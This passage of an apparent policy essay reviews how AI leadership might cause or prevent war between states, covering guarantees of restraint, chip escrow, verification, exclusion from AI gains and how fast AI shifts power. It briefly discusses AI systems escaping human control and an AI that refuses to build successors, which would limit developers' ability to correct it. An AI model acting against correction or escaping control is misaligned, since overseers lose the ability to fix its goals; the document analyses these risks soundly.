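Developers could attempt the second kind of guarantee through a model specification, the document in which a developer describes how its AI should behave. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into these documents, drawing on promises the United States has made in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China, and train their systems to follow these rules. The government could publish its procedure for changing the rules, monitor any removal of them, and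 give few people access to versions of the systems without them.

This could have some value as a signal even if the rules were easy to remove, but it has serious problems as a guarantee. Patell and Guest discuss four of them. First, developers can't yet make AI reliably refuse particular requests. Second, a rival would find it very hard to verify that the known systems were safe, that nobody had secretly retrained them, and that there were no hidden ones. Third, even an AI that followed its rules might help invent something in ordinary research that people could turn into a weapon. Fourth, it might help build a successor that didn't follow the same rules.

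The obvious remedy for the last problem is an AI that refuses to build any successor that lacks the guarantee. But this would deliberately limit developers' ability to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong. The same technique could also make bad rules permanent.

Weapons might be easier to restrict than general-purpose AI. "Active shields" are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack. They would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the leader's arsenal and neither side could make the sensors register a false attack or miss a real one. A missile that switches itself off over a rival's territory would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location.

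The leader could also set up an automatic punishment for striking first, such as cutting off power to its own military data centers. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Such a vote lets states stop a punishment based on a false alarm, but a dominant state might use it to escape a punishment it deserved.

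### Chips as a deposit

The most concrete form of reducible cost is escrow, in which the leader deposits something valuable with a third party and forfeits it by breaking its promise. In the earlier illustration, the deposit would have to be worth more to the leader than the share it had promised. If the laggard needs 22 percent of later benefits worth 10, or 2.2 percent of benefits worth 100, the deposit has to exceed about 2.2, which is more than two periods of current income. If the laggard needs 47 percent of benefits worth 100, the deposit has to exceed 47, which the leader couldn't raise before the growth arrived.

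Patell and Guest identify three difficulties with escrow. One is when to return the deposit, since an aggressive leader could wait to get it back and then attack. They suggest that the United States could instead keep a large number of AI chips indefinitely in a country it doesn't control, and use them remotely for its own work. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Another possibility is to return the deposit some years after AI reaches an agreed level. This would protect rivals only temporarily, but they could use the time to negotiate or catch up.

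The size of the deposit is also hard to set, because it must be small enough for an American government to accept but large enough to deter an aggressive one. To keep its value relative to a growing economy, the deposit could increase over time, or consist of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artifacts.

The remaining difficulty is that a leader strong enough to overpower its rival might also be strong enough to take back the chips it deposited with the host. The host could reduce this danger by destroying the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so that the leader would have to strike the rival and the host at once.

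Chips abroad would also have commercial value, and the leader could let the host use some of them. That would combine sharing with a guarantee of restraint. But the host would have to be independent enough to act against the United States, and American officials might not want to let such a country control a large part of the American computing supply. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

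### What each side could check

Chips are easier to verify than intentions. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists video inspections of data centers, including live tours directed by an auditor, as relatively established. A newer method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to trusted servers in known locations. The paper is mainly about enforcing export controls, but it suggests that enforcing them would be a good way to test methods for later international agreements.

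States could also send inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centers as feasible now, although they take a lot of labor and can't provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, which would add surprise visits, destructive tests on hardware samples, and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

Undeclared sites remain a problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis for its estimate that outsiders could detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. The paper also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and what would happen after either discovered a violation. The second question matters especially to a laggard facing a dominant state, because discovering a violation would help the laggard little if it couldn't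 respond.

Even a full count of the chips wouldn't show what the AI running on them would do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this problem with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, for which experts developed equipment that could tell missile types apart by the neutrons they emitted. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

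Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control because civilian and military systems look alike and both are so widespread that inspections thorough enough to tell them apart would expose commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel whose members would make military AI recognizable, perhaps by giving it distinct hardware or a verifiable watermark. This would make restraint easier to observe, but it depends on members not disguising military work as civilian.

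These problems may matter less if neither side wants to dominate. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) consider a treaty against building superintelligence and argue that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back as long as the other does too. If so, rational states would need to verify each other's restraint but would seldom need to enforce it, provided each state can still resume the race.

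### How much reassurance would be enough

Patell and Guest concede that their measures would probably fail to reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. But they think real governments would be less certain. A rival might doubt that AI can confer such an advantage, that the United States is about to gain it, or that the United States would use it to dominate other countries.

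The probabilities behind these doubts multiply. Suppose a laggard tolerates a 10 percent risk of trampling, as in the earlier example, and puts the chance of each of the three conditions at one half, given the ones before it. The total risk is then 12.5 percent, and the leader can prevent an attack by persuading the laggard that the chance of the leader wanting to trample anyone is 40 percent instead of 50. If the laggard is certain about the technology and the American lead, the leader has to get the laggard's estimate of that chance down to 10 percent. A set of fairly weak signals might achieve the smaller change but probably not the larger one.

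The rival might also expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case it would need to trust the United States for only a few years. In *Beyond the Thucydides Trap?*, Cuihong Cai (2025) of Fudan University describes great-power relations in the age of AI as "symbiotic competition," in which rivalry and dependence go together. Cai wants China to strengthen its own technology while cooperating with other countries. A government that shared this outlook would be easier to reassure than one that expected conquest, though one scholar's view is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

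What the leading state says about AI affects these beliefs. Mueller advises a leading state not to exaggerate how much AI will change the balance of power, but notes that American officials have less influence over this than companies seeking investment. Companies that advertise AI as a source of overwhelming power therefore make the state's promises of restraint harder to believe.

### Resilience instead of trust

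Mazarr, who rejects deterrence by sabotage, proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would work together against dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also limit how it used new AI capabilities, to avoid appearing to want to subjugate others.

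Mazarr doesn't think such promises would be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. The rest of his strategy is meant to make trust less necessary. The United States would gather better intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing so it doesn't fall decisively behind, and above all become harder to hurt. It would disperse and protect its data centers, improve cybersecurity, and prepare its people and infrastructure to keep working after an attack. He compares this to the Cold War superpowers' ability to retaliate after any first strike.

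RAND's David Frelinger and Karl Mueller take a similar approach, also drawing on the Cold War, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and leave future leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

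These strategies would protect the United States against China better than they would reassure China. If American data centers become harder to attack, China loses one of its few ways to punish a broken promise. Mueller writes in his earlier chapter that a state can't both make itself as safe as possible and reassure its rival by remaining vulnerable. He adds that sharing technology may reduce a rival's suspicion while increasing its ability to attack.

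China's own resilience would reassure it. If the leader could dominate China only at great loss to itself, China would have something to bargain with and would no longer have to rely on promises. The United States can't provide this resilience, but it can avoid undermining it, for example by not trying to track every Chinese missile submarine. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes chose nuclear forces that favored stability over forces better suited to winning a nuclear war. Patell and Guest cite this as a precedent for restraint out of self-interest.

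### AI as the enforcer

AI might also enforce agreements between great powers, which currently lack an enforcer. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AI agents could serve as commitment devices, carrying out an agreed action when complicated conditions are met. Two states might instruct such an agent to release a payment each year, or to shut down a data center if either broke the rules.

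More ambitiously, rivals could give AI systems control of their most powerful weapons, with instructions to enforce a settlement that both prefer to war. The rivals could inspect each other's models, hold them in joint custody, or train a new one together. Verification wouldn't have to be perfect, because each side would only need to trust the settlement more than the alternative. States have occasionally created an authority above themselves, as when the American states formed a federal government, though they were not bitter enemies.

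The settlement would still depend on solving the verification problem it is supposed to overcome. One side might sabotage the joint model during training, and each tool for detecting sabotage would need checking too. Political leaders would also have to trust the resulting model with their countries' survival. That trust might grow gradually as AI took over more of their armed forces, but it would then probably come late in the process.

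The power to make binding commitments can also do harm. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that states could use it for extortion and brinkmanship, since a threat is more frightening if nobody can call it off. Patell and Guest worry that rivals might pressure the United States into commitments that go far beyond respecting the rivals' sovereignty. A permanent settlement would reflect the balance of power on the day it took effect, so a laggard that signed late could receive very little. Leaders could also agree to protect their own rule at their citizens' expense.

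Timing may be the most serious problem. Faster progress in AI could give states better tools for making agreements, but it could also shift the balance of power faster, which would make agreements harder to reach. A state that expects to fall hopelessly behind within months can't wait years for an enforcer it trusts.

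## The case that exclusion from the gains breeds conflict

Most countries can't build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), so the leading states don't have to pay them to stay out of the race. A common worry is that if these countries get little of the new wealth, they will resist the states that have it, turn to a rival power, or collapse. Powell's mismatch argument gives little reason to fear that they will fight, because a state that is both poor and weak can't expect a war to get it more than it already has. If exclusion does lead to war, the cause must be something other than poverty, most likely dependence.

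### What states without frontier AI stand to lose

Dennis and colleagues warn that a leading state could use other countries' reliance on its AI to extract political concessions, as states that control oil or financial networks do now. A dependent government might also struggle to regulate foreign-designed systems that its citizens use. And it might have less to bargain with, because many poorer countries compete by offering cheap labor, and automation could erode that advantage.

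Such a country lacks technological self-determination, which Dennis and colleagues define as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own people's values, needs and interests, without undue outside control. Help from abroad doesn't always provide this and can take it away. A provider might forbid the recipient to develop competing models or require it to use only the provider's cloud. If the provider later broke its promise to share, a country that had planned around the help could end up more vulnerable than before.

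In the Tech Policy Press article on benefit sharing, Joanna Wiaterek and Jan Pieter Snoeij add that rivalry between the United States and China pressures other countries to choose between them as allies and suppliers. Foreign aid creates the same pressure, but middle powers supply less AI than aid, so countries have fewer alternatives. Wiaterek and Snoeij also point to benefit sharing's poor record in other fields. For example, developing countries provide genetic material for medical research but usually don't receive the resulting benefits, such as products for fighting pandemics.

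Some of these countries do have leverage. Wiaterek and Snoeij describe India as the largest open market for technology giants and OpenAI's second-largest market, and suggest it might demand both access to frontier systems and the means to develop them at home. Few other countries have a market that size.

These are complaints about fairness and autonomy, and neither article predicts that the excluded will go to war. The moral case for sharing doesn't depend on such a prediction. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it, on five grounds: human rights, the good that sharing could do, the luck of where a person is born, the shared human effort behind all knowledge, and injustice in the world economy. One of its examples is the obstetric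 forceps, which a family of London barber-surgeons kept secret for over three generations to protect its business, while mothers and babies died in births it could have made safer. Preventing war is not among the five grounds, so the claim is just as strong for a country that could never threaten anyone.

### The fear of being cut off

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether trade makes war less likely. Liberals say it does, because war would destroy the benefits of trade. Realists reply that trade also makes states vulnerable to being cut off, which gives them a reason to seize what they need. Dale Copeland's book *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) argues that either side can be right. A state that depends on trade has a good reason to keep the peace if it expects that trade to continue, but may prefer to fight if it expects to lose it. Copeland defended this theory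 of trade expectations against three reviewers in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, by McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016).

In his example, a state would produce 100 units without trade. Trade raises its output to 110, but the state specializes to trade, so its output would fall to 85 if its partner cut it off. Its dependence is therefore 25 units, rather than the 10 it gains from trade. Suppose this state could expect the equivalent of 95 units from a war.

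| The state's situation | Output it expects in peace | Better choice if war is worth 95 |
|---|---|---|
| It has never traded | 100 | Peace |
| It trades and expects to continue | 110 | Peace |
| It trades and expects to be cut off | 85 | War |

The state that has never traded is poorer than the trading state but has no reason to fight. The trading state does better by fighting once it believes trade has less than a 40 percent chance of continuing, even if trade is still normal.

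One reviewer, Patrick Shea, objected that a state can adapt after a cut-off and eventually get back to 100. Copeland replied that this is little comfort if its rivals have meanwhile grown to 115, 120 and 130. He assumes that leaders care only about their country's long-term security, so they worry about its output relative to other states' output.

Suppose a country hands its tax collection and medical records to a foreign AI system and dismisses its own experts. If the provider withdraws access, the country could be worse off than one that never adopted AI. Unreliable access may therefore be more dangerous than no access. Downloading the model weights would avoid part of the problem, although the country would still need chips to run them and would miss later improvements.

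Copeland's answer to Shea also suggests how a country that never had access to AI might come to feel threatened. It may not mind much that a distant superpower is growing faster, but it will mind if a hostile neighbor has AI and it does not. Any resulting war would probably be between the neighbors, and the superpower might be involved only as one side's supplier.

### The oil embargo of 1941

The best-known case of a dependent state attacking its supplier is Japan's war with the United States. Japan had few raw materials and had been conquering territory to get them since the 1890s. It took Taiwan, then the Liaotung peninsula in China, and by 1932 Manchuria. A long war with China began in 1937. In August 1940 Japan's foreign minister, Matsuoka Yosuke, extended the planned Japanese sphere to include the Dutch East Indies, Malaya, Burma, India and Australia. The United States opposed this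 expansion, at first with speeches and "moral embargoes" on trade.

According to *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018), Matsuoka wanted Japan to attack the Soviet Union from the east after Germany invaded it in June 1941. On July 2 the government decided instead to advance south, toward the oil of Southeast Asia, and accepted that this might mean war with Britain and the United States. The advance began on July 24, and the United States responded by cutting off oil sales. Japan had bought much of its oil from America and could not replace that supply.

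The Japanese government tried three times to negotiate an end to the sanctions. By late November it was clear that President Roosevelt would not relent, and on December 7 Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Japan's economy was less than a quarter the size of America's, and many of its leaders thought they would probably lose.

This fits Copeland's theory well. Japan's leaders thought their economy might eventually recover from the loss of oil, but that in the meantime the United States and the Soviet Union, which had plenty of oil, would overtake Japan in regional military power. They tried diplomacy first and turned to war when they lost hope of restoring trade.

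But the embargo was a response to Japanese expansion, so it can't have caused the ambitions that provoked it. Copeland also argues that Roosevelt kept the sanctions because Japan would have used any restored oil supply to attack the Soviet Union, which was barely holding out against Germany. Shea asked what difference the embargo made if Japan would have gone to war either way. In his reply, Copeland agreed that Japan was determined to attack either north or south. His theory is meant to explain why Japan fought the United States rather than the Soviet Union.

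On that account, Japan would have fought someone anyway, and the embargo only determined whom. The embargo may even have prevented a war with the Soviet Union, since Shea points out that Japan became less threatening toward it after the oil stopped. Similarly, the leader in AI may make itself the target by cutting off an expansionist state. If states are often excluded because they were already hostile, as Japan was, counting how often excluded states fight will exaggerate the effect of excluding them.

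Benjamin Fordham, another of the reviewers, thought part of the explanation lay in Japan's domestic politics. Political assassinations and other pressures had left in power leaders who would rather risk a war they expected to lose than give up Japan's position as a great power. Different leaders might have accepted the loss of oil. Other scholars, whom Monteiro and Debs cite, think Japan's leaders were too optimistic.

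Fordham also doubted Copeland's broader evidence. Copeland examined 40 periods between 1790 and 1991 and found support for his theory in 86.7 percent of the relevant cases. But all of these periods involved crises or wars, so they leave out long stretches of peace when trade may have done much to prevent conflict, such as the peace between Britain and the United States after their dispute over Venezuela in 1895–96.

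### Why a weak state might fight its supplier

Fear of decline doesn't fully explain Japan's decision, because the weakness that made Japan dependent also made it likely to lose a war. Monteiro and Debs argue that weakness can make peace even less attractive than war. In their model, a weaker state invests in its economy, and a stronger state can then use tariffs or sanctions to take part of the proceeds. The weaker state can keep only as much as its military strength lets it demand. Knowing this, it invests too little, and both states lose the growth that more investment would have brought.

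Suppose an investment of I produces output worth 20 times the square root of I. A state that keeps all its output does best by investing 100, which produces 200 and leaves a gain of 100. If the challenger has a 30 percent chance of winning a war, it expects to keep about 30 percent of its output, so it invests only 9. That produces 60, and the two states together gain 51 under peace, which is 49 less than the possible 100. The winner of a war could invest freely from then on, so if the war would cost the two sides less than 49 in total, no peaceful bargain is better for both than fighting.

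| Challenger's chance of winning | Investment in peace | Combined gain in peace | Growth lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 51 | 49 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| 80% | 64 | 96 | 4 |

If a war would cost 30 in total, only the weakest of these three challengers ends up at war. In this model, even a rising state may fight, because its growth depends on the hegemon's permission. Japan's economy had grown from 15 percent of America's in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940, so its attack on the United States is hard to explain with a theory in which only declining states start wars.

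Poor countries could face the same problem with AI. A government may hesitate to train thousands of programmers to use an American system if the United States could later raise the price or demand political favors in return for access. Monteiro and Debs think the danger is greatest when the weaker state has no large sphere of influence and international rules do little to restrain the stronger one. Trade rules such as those of the World Trade Organization help because they deter states from singling out one country. Wiaterek and Snoeij note that no comparable shared rules govern access to AI.

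But war offers the challenger a way out only if victory would let its economy grow. Japan could hope to capture oil wells in the Dutch East Indies and run them. A country that depends on American AI models would not gain control of them by sinking American ships, and it would probably lose access to them as soon as the fighting started.

### Wealth that an army can reach

In *The geography of interstate resource wars*, Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2015) tested how much it matters whether an army can reach the wealth. They reasoned that oil near a border is easier to seize and hold than oil deep inside a country. Their 2013 working paper of the same name covered 606 pairs of countries from 1946 to 2008, all of which shared a border or were separated by no more than 400 miles of water. They measured how far each country's oil fields were from the other country and recorded every year in which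 the pair fought a war or one side used force in some other way, such as a blockade or a border clash.

Their preferred analysis compares each country's relations with its different neighbors and controls for population, income, military strength, democracy, trade, alliances and past conflict.

| Oil in the pair of countries | Estimated chance of conflict per year |
|---|---|
| Neither has oil | 3.1% |
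| One has oil, right at the border | 11.6% |
| One has oil, as far from the border as possible | About the same as with no oil |
| Both have oil, one at the border and one far away | 8.6% |
| Both have oil, at equal middling distances | 4.1% |

Most of these conflicts were small. Full wars, with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year, occurred in only 0.4 percent of observations. The results could also reflect other differences between pairs of countries. When Caselli and colleagues compared each pair only with itself over time, most of the effects were no longer statistically significant, because there were too few new discoveries and border changes to measure them.

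The location of oil affected conflict much more than unequal oil wealth did. Caselli and colleagues found very little evidence that a country's total oil production or reserves had a separate effect. A poor country next to an oil-rich one was not especially likely to fight it unless the oil was close enough to seize.

An American data center is more like an oil field thousands of miles from the border. An invader that captured one would need electricity, engineers and replacement chips to keep it running, and its operators could delete the model weights first. An excluded state that wants the technology would do better to steal the weights over the internet, which can cause a serious dispute but doesn't require an invasion.

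Some of the resources AI depends on are easier to reach. Taiwan's chip factories are close to China, although China probably could not run them without foreign equipment and expertise. Mines and power plants are easier to capture and use than chip factories. If AI made copper or natural gas much more valuable, neighboring countries that had no part in developing AI could again fight over these resources.

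Evidence on economic development is more reassuring about wealth in general. In *The Capitalist Peace*, Gartzke (2007) found that development, free markets and similar foreign-policy interests were all associated with fewer militarized disputes and wars between states. These factors also accounted for the peace that standard statistical tests had attributed to democracy. Development may reduce conflict partly because a developed economy's wealth lies largely in skills, organization and finance, which an army can't easily seize. AI would add to this kind of wealth.

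If Gartzke is right, exclusion from AI could still remove some of the conditions for peace by keeping poor countries poor or closing markets to them, but it wouldn't give anyone a particular reason to attack the AI leader. However, in the exchange published by McAllister and colleagues, Shea warns that democracy and trade are so closely related that it is hard to separate their effects statistically. Copeland disagrees because democracies traded little with each other in the 1930s. Neither Gartzke's results nor the oil study can show how states would react if a few countries suddenly became many times richer than the rest.

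### What weak states do instead

The main objection to the case for conflict is that most excluded states are far too weak to fight the leader. Japan had one of the world's strongest navies in 1941, but a country with a small army and no frontier AI has no comparable military option, however unfair it thinks its position is. Such a country is more likely to submit, find another patron, or suffer violence at home.

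Submission would leave little trace in the statistics on war. A government might grant military bases, change its vote at the United Nations or drop a planned regulation in order to keep its access to AI. Dennis and colleagues fear this coercion, which could be peaceful and stable. People who value self-determination have good reason to object to it, but they can't cite a rising risk of war as proof that it is happening.

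Countries can turn to a rival power more easily while AI has more than one supplier. The best downloadable models are Chinese, so the United States can't exclude a country from AI as completely as it cut Japan off from American oil. Weak states have recently changed patrons quickly, though not because of AI. Three military governments in the Sahel, the region south of the Sahara, expelled French troops and brought in Russian paramilitaries. Armenia turned from Russia toward the West after Azerbaijan's military operation in 2023, when Russia was busy in Ukraine. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that such changes are destabilizing. The client's enemies may be tempted to test a new patron's promises, and a departing patron may leave nobody to deter an attack.

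Violence at home is the hardest of these outcomes to predict. Dennis and colleagues suggest that unemployment and inequality caused by automation could lead to political polarization and social unrest. Germany between the world wars is an extreme example of a dependent economy losing outside support. Monteiro and Debs report that Germany received 27 billion marks in private American loans between 1921 and 1931, more than the 19.1 billion it had to pay in war reparations. Long-term lending dried up from late 1928, and by early 1933 a third of the labor force was out of work. The Nazis exploited the resentment and came to power. But Germany was a potential great power with an unusual grievance, and a poorer country in a similar crisis would be more likely to see violence at home than to attack its neighbors.

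Kempkey and colleagues examine three possible effects of civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving minor powers: a higher chance of war between great powers, greater expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, and greater expected harm from AI systems escaping human control. They conclude that the first two are likely and that the third is plausible but too speculative for even a rough estimate. They therefore reject the usual assumption that smaller wars matter far less than great-power war. However, they judge only the direction of each effect, not its size, and they don't estimate the risk of great-power war for comparison.

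A smaller war becomes a great-power war directly only if great powers join opposite sides, the fighting escalates, and attempts to calm it fail. Kempkey and colleagues multiply the chances of these steps. Suppose great powers join opposite sides in 20 percent of smaller wars, 10 percent of those cases begin to escalate, and diplomacy contains 95 percent of the escalations. Each smaller war would then have a 0.1 percent chance of becoming a great-power war. Doubling the number of smaller wars would double the total danger, but so would a drop in diplomacy's success rate from 95 to 90 percent.

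None of the dozens of proxy wars during the Cold War led to direct war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this to careful crisis management rather than low risk. Between 1977 and 1984, for instance, American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms, and officials had to assess each one. AI could leave leaders less time for such checks and flood them with false information, though it could also improve early warning. The Cold War record is still the best evidence available, and it suggests that any one smaller war is unlikely to grow into a great-power war.

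The argument about terrorism rests partly on how quickly fighting methods spread. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. In conflict zones, such groups can learn to use equipment under real conditions, which they can't learn from a manual. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that so far human skill has spread this way, rather than knowledge of AI.

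The study begins with wars already under way, so it doesn't show that exclusion from AI's wealth would cause more wars. Every path to catastrophe it describes requires that minor powers or armed groups obtain capable AI. A leader in AI that withheld its most dangerous systems could therefore make smaller wars less likely to lead to catastrophe, even if it had helped to start those wars by withholding the income and public services that AI makes possible.

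## The case that AI will shift power too slowly to cause war

Preventive attacks, technology-sharing bargains and guarantees of restraint all respond to the fear that AI will change the balance of power faster than states can adjust. If the change is slow, states don't need such drastic remedies because they can renegotiate gradually, as in the example where the laggard's decline takes three periods instead of one. A state that dislikes its position also has time to try to improve it.

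People who expect AI to shift power slowly argue that a state has to build and reorganize a great deal before AI makes it stronger, and that its rivals will be doing the same in the meantime. They can believe this and still think AI is important.

### What would have to be true for an attack to pay

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assume that rapid progress toward AGI continues and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430* from the published RAND report.

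The first variable is the shift in power that leaders expect. The danger of war is greatest if they believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to develop AGI to keep its advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up.

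The second is how well an attack would work. This depends on whether AGI development relies on a few data centers that a rival could destroy, so the RAND report recommends dispersing and hardening data centers and building redundant ones. The third is what the attacker would lose, including through retaliation. The fourth is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, since a government that expects to be weaker but left alone has little reason to attack. Leaders may think conflict is inevitable because they expect a war or because they expect the rival to make excessive demands once it is stronger.

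The overall risk can be low even if each of these conditions is fairly plausible, partly because several of them have to hold at once. Suppose that a state would lose 20 if its rival gained a decisive advantage and exploited it, and would lose 2 by attacking. Attacking is worthwhile if it prevents a larger expected loss than it causes. The expected loss it prevents is 20 multiplied by the chance of the shift in power, the chance that the rival would exploit its advantage, and the chance that an attack would prevent the shift. If the rival has nuclear weapons, suppose the attack also carries a 5 percent risk of a nuclear war in which the state would lose 100, which adds 5 to the expected loss from attacking.

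| Situation | Chance of a decisive shift | Chance the rival exploits it | Chance an attack prevents it | Loss avoided | Cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 2 | Attack |
| Leaders expect AI to spread slowly | 25% | 50% | 50% | 1.25 | 2 | Wait |
| The rival disperses its data centers | 50% | 50% | 25% | 1.25 | 2 | Wait |
| The rival has nuclear weapons | 50% | 50% | 50% | 2.5 | 7 | Wait |
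| The same, but leaders fear the worst | 90% | 90% | 50% | 8.1 | 7 | Attack |

The numbers are invented, but the last row resembles the case that most worries the RAND researchers. Leaders "might roll the iron dice" and attack if they believe both that AGI will leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them and that they can prevent this by force without setting off a general war.

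The published version of *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* compares three scenarios and finds that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The framework suggests this is because a state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may be able to use it to attack more effectively and with fewer resources. A state without AGI would have to guess at its capabilities and attack an enemy that may soon become much stronger.

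On this argument, the leader is more likely to attack than the laggard, which reverses the usual worry about a desperate laggard. The leader would attack to defend its monopoly on AGI, so being willing to let its rival have AGI would remove that motive. Paying the laggard not to attack would address the less likely of the two attacks.

### Five routes from AGI to power

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that AGI would not automatically bring the United States or China geopolitical dominance. To do that, AGI would have to perform particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. CNAS describes five mechanisms through which a state might gain or lose power: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, loss of control over the AI, and the political effects of the other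 four.

Economic growth can stall when new designs are hard to put into production. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives the example of an AGI with brilliant ideas for making drone swarms work. People would still have to turn those ideas into factories and production processes, and make many small policy decisions. These people have different goals and knowledge, and Fearon argues that no amount of intelligence removes the difficulty of combining what they know into collective action. AI could take over some of this work, but governments and companies would first have to agree to let it.

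A state whose AI systems supplied much of the world's news and advice could gain great influence over what people believe. But it would need to keep competitors out, and people can already choose between American and Chinese systems. Fearon also expects AGI to help individuals and small groups run more effective influence campaigns. That would weaken governments, including the leading state's, by making it harder for their societies to act together.

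Even after a new weapon is manufactured, an army has to reorganize around it before it is much use, which adds a second delay. Cyberattacks seem faster, but Fearon points out that they also make commanders less confident that their own systems will work, since nobody can be sure whether a failure was caused by a fault or by the enemy. He thinks this could be "a mild force for peace" if both sides had the problem. He allows for a serious exception, where one side's AGI finds all the enemy's intrusions and at the same time disables the enemy's communications. That could greatly strengthen an ordinary offensive, at least for a while.

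*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* instead divides the possible advantages into better decisions and faster decisions. It argues that existing political and military realities limit both, for somewhat different reasons.

The remaining two mechanisms could weaken the leader. A state that lost control of its AI might lose its gains, although its rivals could suffer too. Rapid automation could also damage social cohesion, and CNAS recommends programs to soften the effects on society at home and abroad. A country might therefore have the world's best AI and a growing economy but a government too preoccupied with unrest to exploit them.

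CNAS still warns that the race could raise the risk of military conflict in several ways. It recommends that American officials rehearse deciding whether and how to halt a Chinese AGI project, and that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first.

It may also be hard to tell when AGI has arrived. CNAS distinguishes four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. But it warns that the phases could be hard to tell apart if AGI doesn't emerge at a distinct, observable moment. A government would then have no obvious last chance to attack, and it might not notice that it had already fallen behind.

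### Why spread may matter more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the historical case for gradual change in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computers, is the one that spreads it most widely through its economy. This differs from a common view that a country rises by inventing the most important new technologies and dominating the industries that grow up around them. Spreading a technology through an economy takes decades, and it depends more on large numbers of ordinary engineers and technicians than on a few brilliant inventors.

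Ding's cases include the rise of the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany led in the chemical industry, one of the most advanced of its time, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardized manufacturing across many industries. Similarly, Japan led in parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and he attributes this largely to America's greater success in spreading the use of computers.

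If AI follows this pattern, being first to build AGI would matter less than training people to use it and getting it into hospitals, factories and government offices. A rival could watch this happen for years and copy the most successful methods. It would have no single laboratory to bomb, since the advantage would lie in the skills of millions of people. However, people had to install the technologies Ding studied, whereas AI might itself write the software, train the workers and redesign the factory. If so, the delays of earlier industrial revolutions are a poor guide.

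In a related argument from February 2026, OpenAI said that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic changes have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of its examples is the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude. Its makers meant it for commercial navigation, but it also helped European navies reach countries that had previously been safe from them. The example supports Ding's emphasis on civilian technology, but it also shows that such technology can leave some states less secure.

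Even if AI spreads slowly, the laggard may not catch up. RAND has modeled an AGI leader and a follower with separate gaps in how good their technology is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Better technology makes wider use easier, and the leader learns from wider use how to improve the technology and earns income to buy more hardware. This cycle could widen a modest lead even without a sudden breakthrough, although a hardware shortage could slow it.

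Slow change gives governments time to bargain, but they may not use it. Half of the cases in Organski and Kugler's data where one country overtook another in power involved a war.

### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

Even a rapid shift in wealth might not matter much to the survival of nuclear-armed states. Fearon argues that AGI would not make it safe to invade such a state, partly because no intelligence could predict certain choices. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose a line of attack, AGI cannot predict the choice because it lacks the necessary details about the toss. A defender can decide where to move its missile launchers in the same way.

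Fearon also draws on Edward Geist, a RAND researcher who wrote a book on AI and nuclear war. An attacker would have to combine data from a huge number of sensors into an accurate picture of where every weapon is. Geist argues that this problem may be too hard for any possible computer, and that the defender can make it harder by adding decoys. A cyberattack on the defender's command system would not require finding the weapons, but Fearon expects its effects to be temporary. The attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

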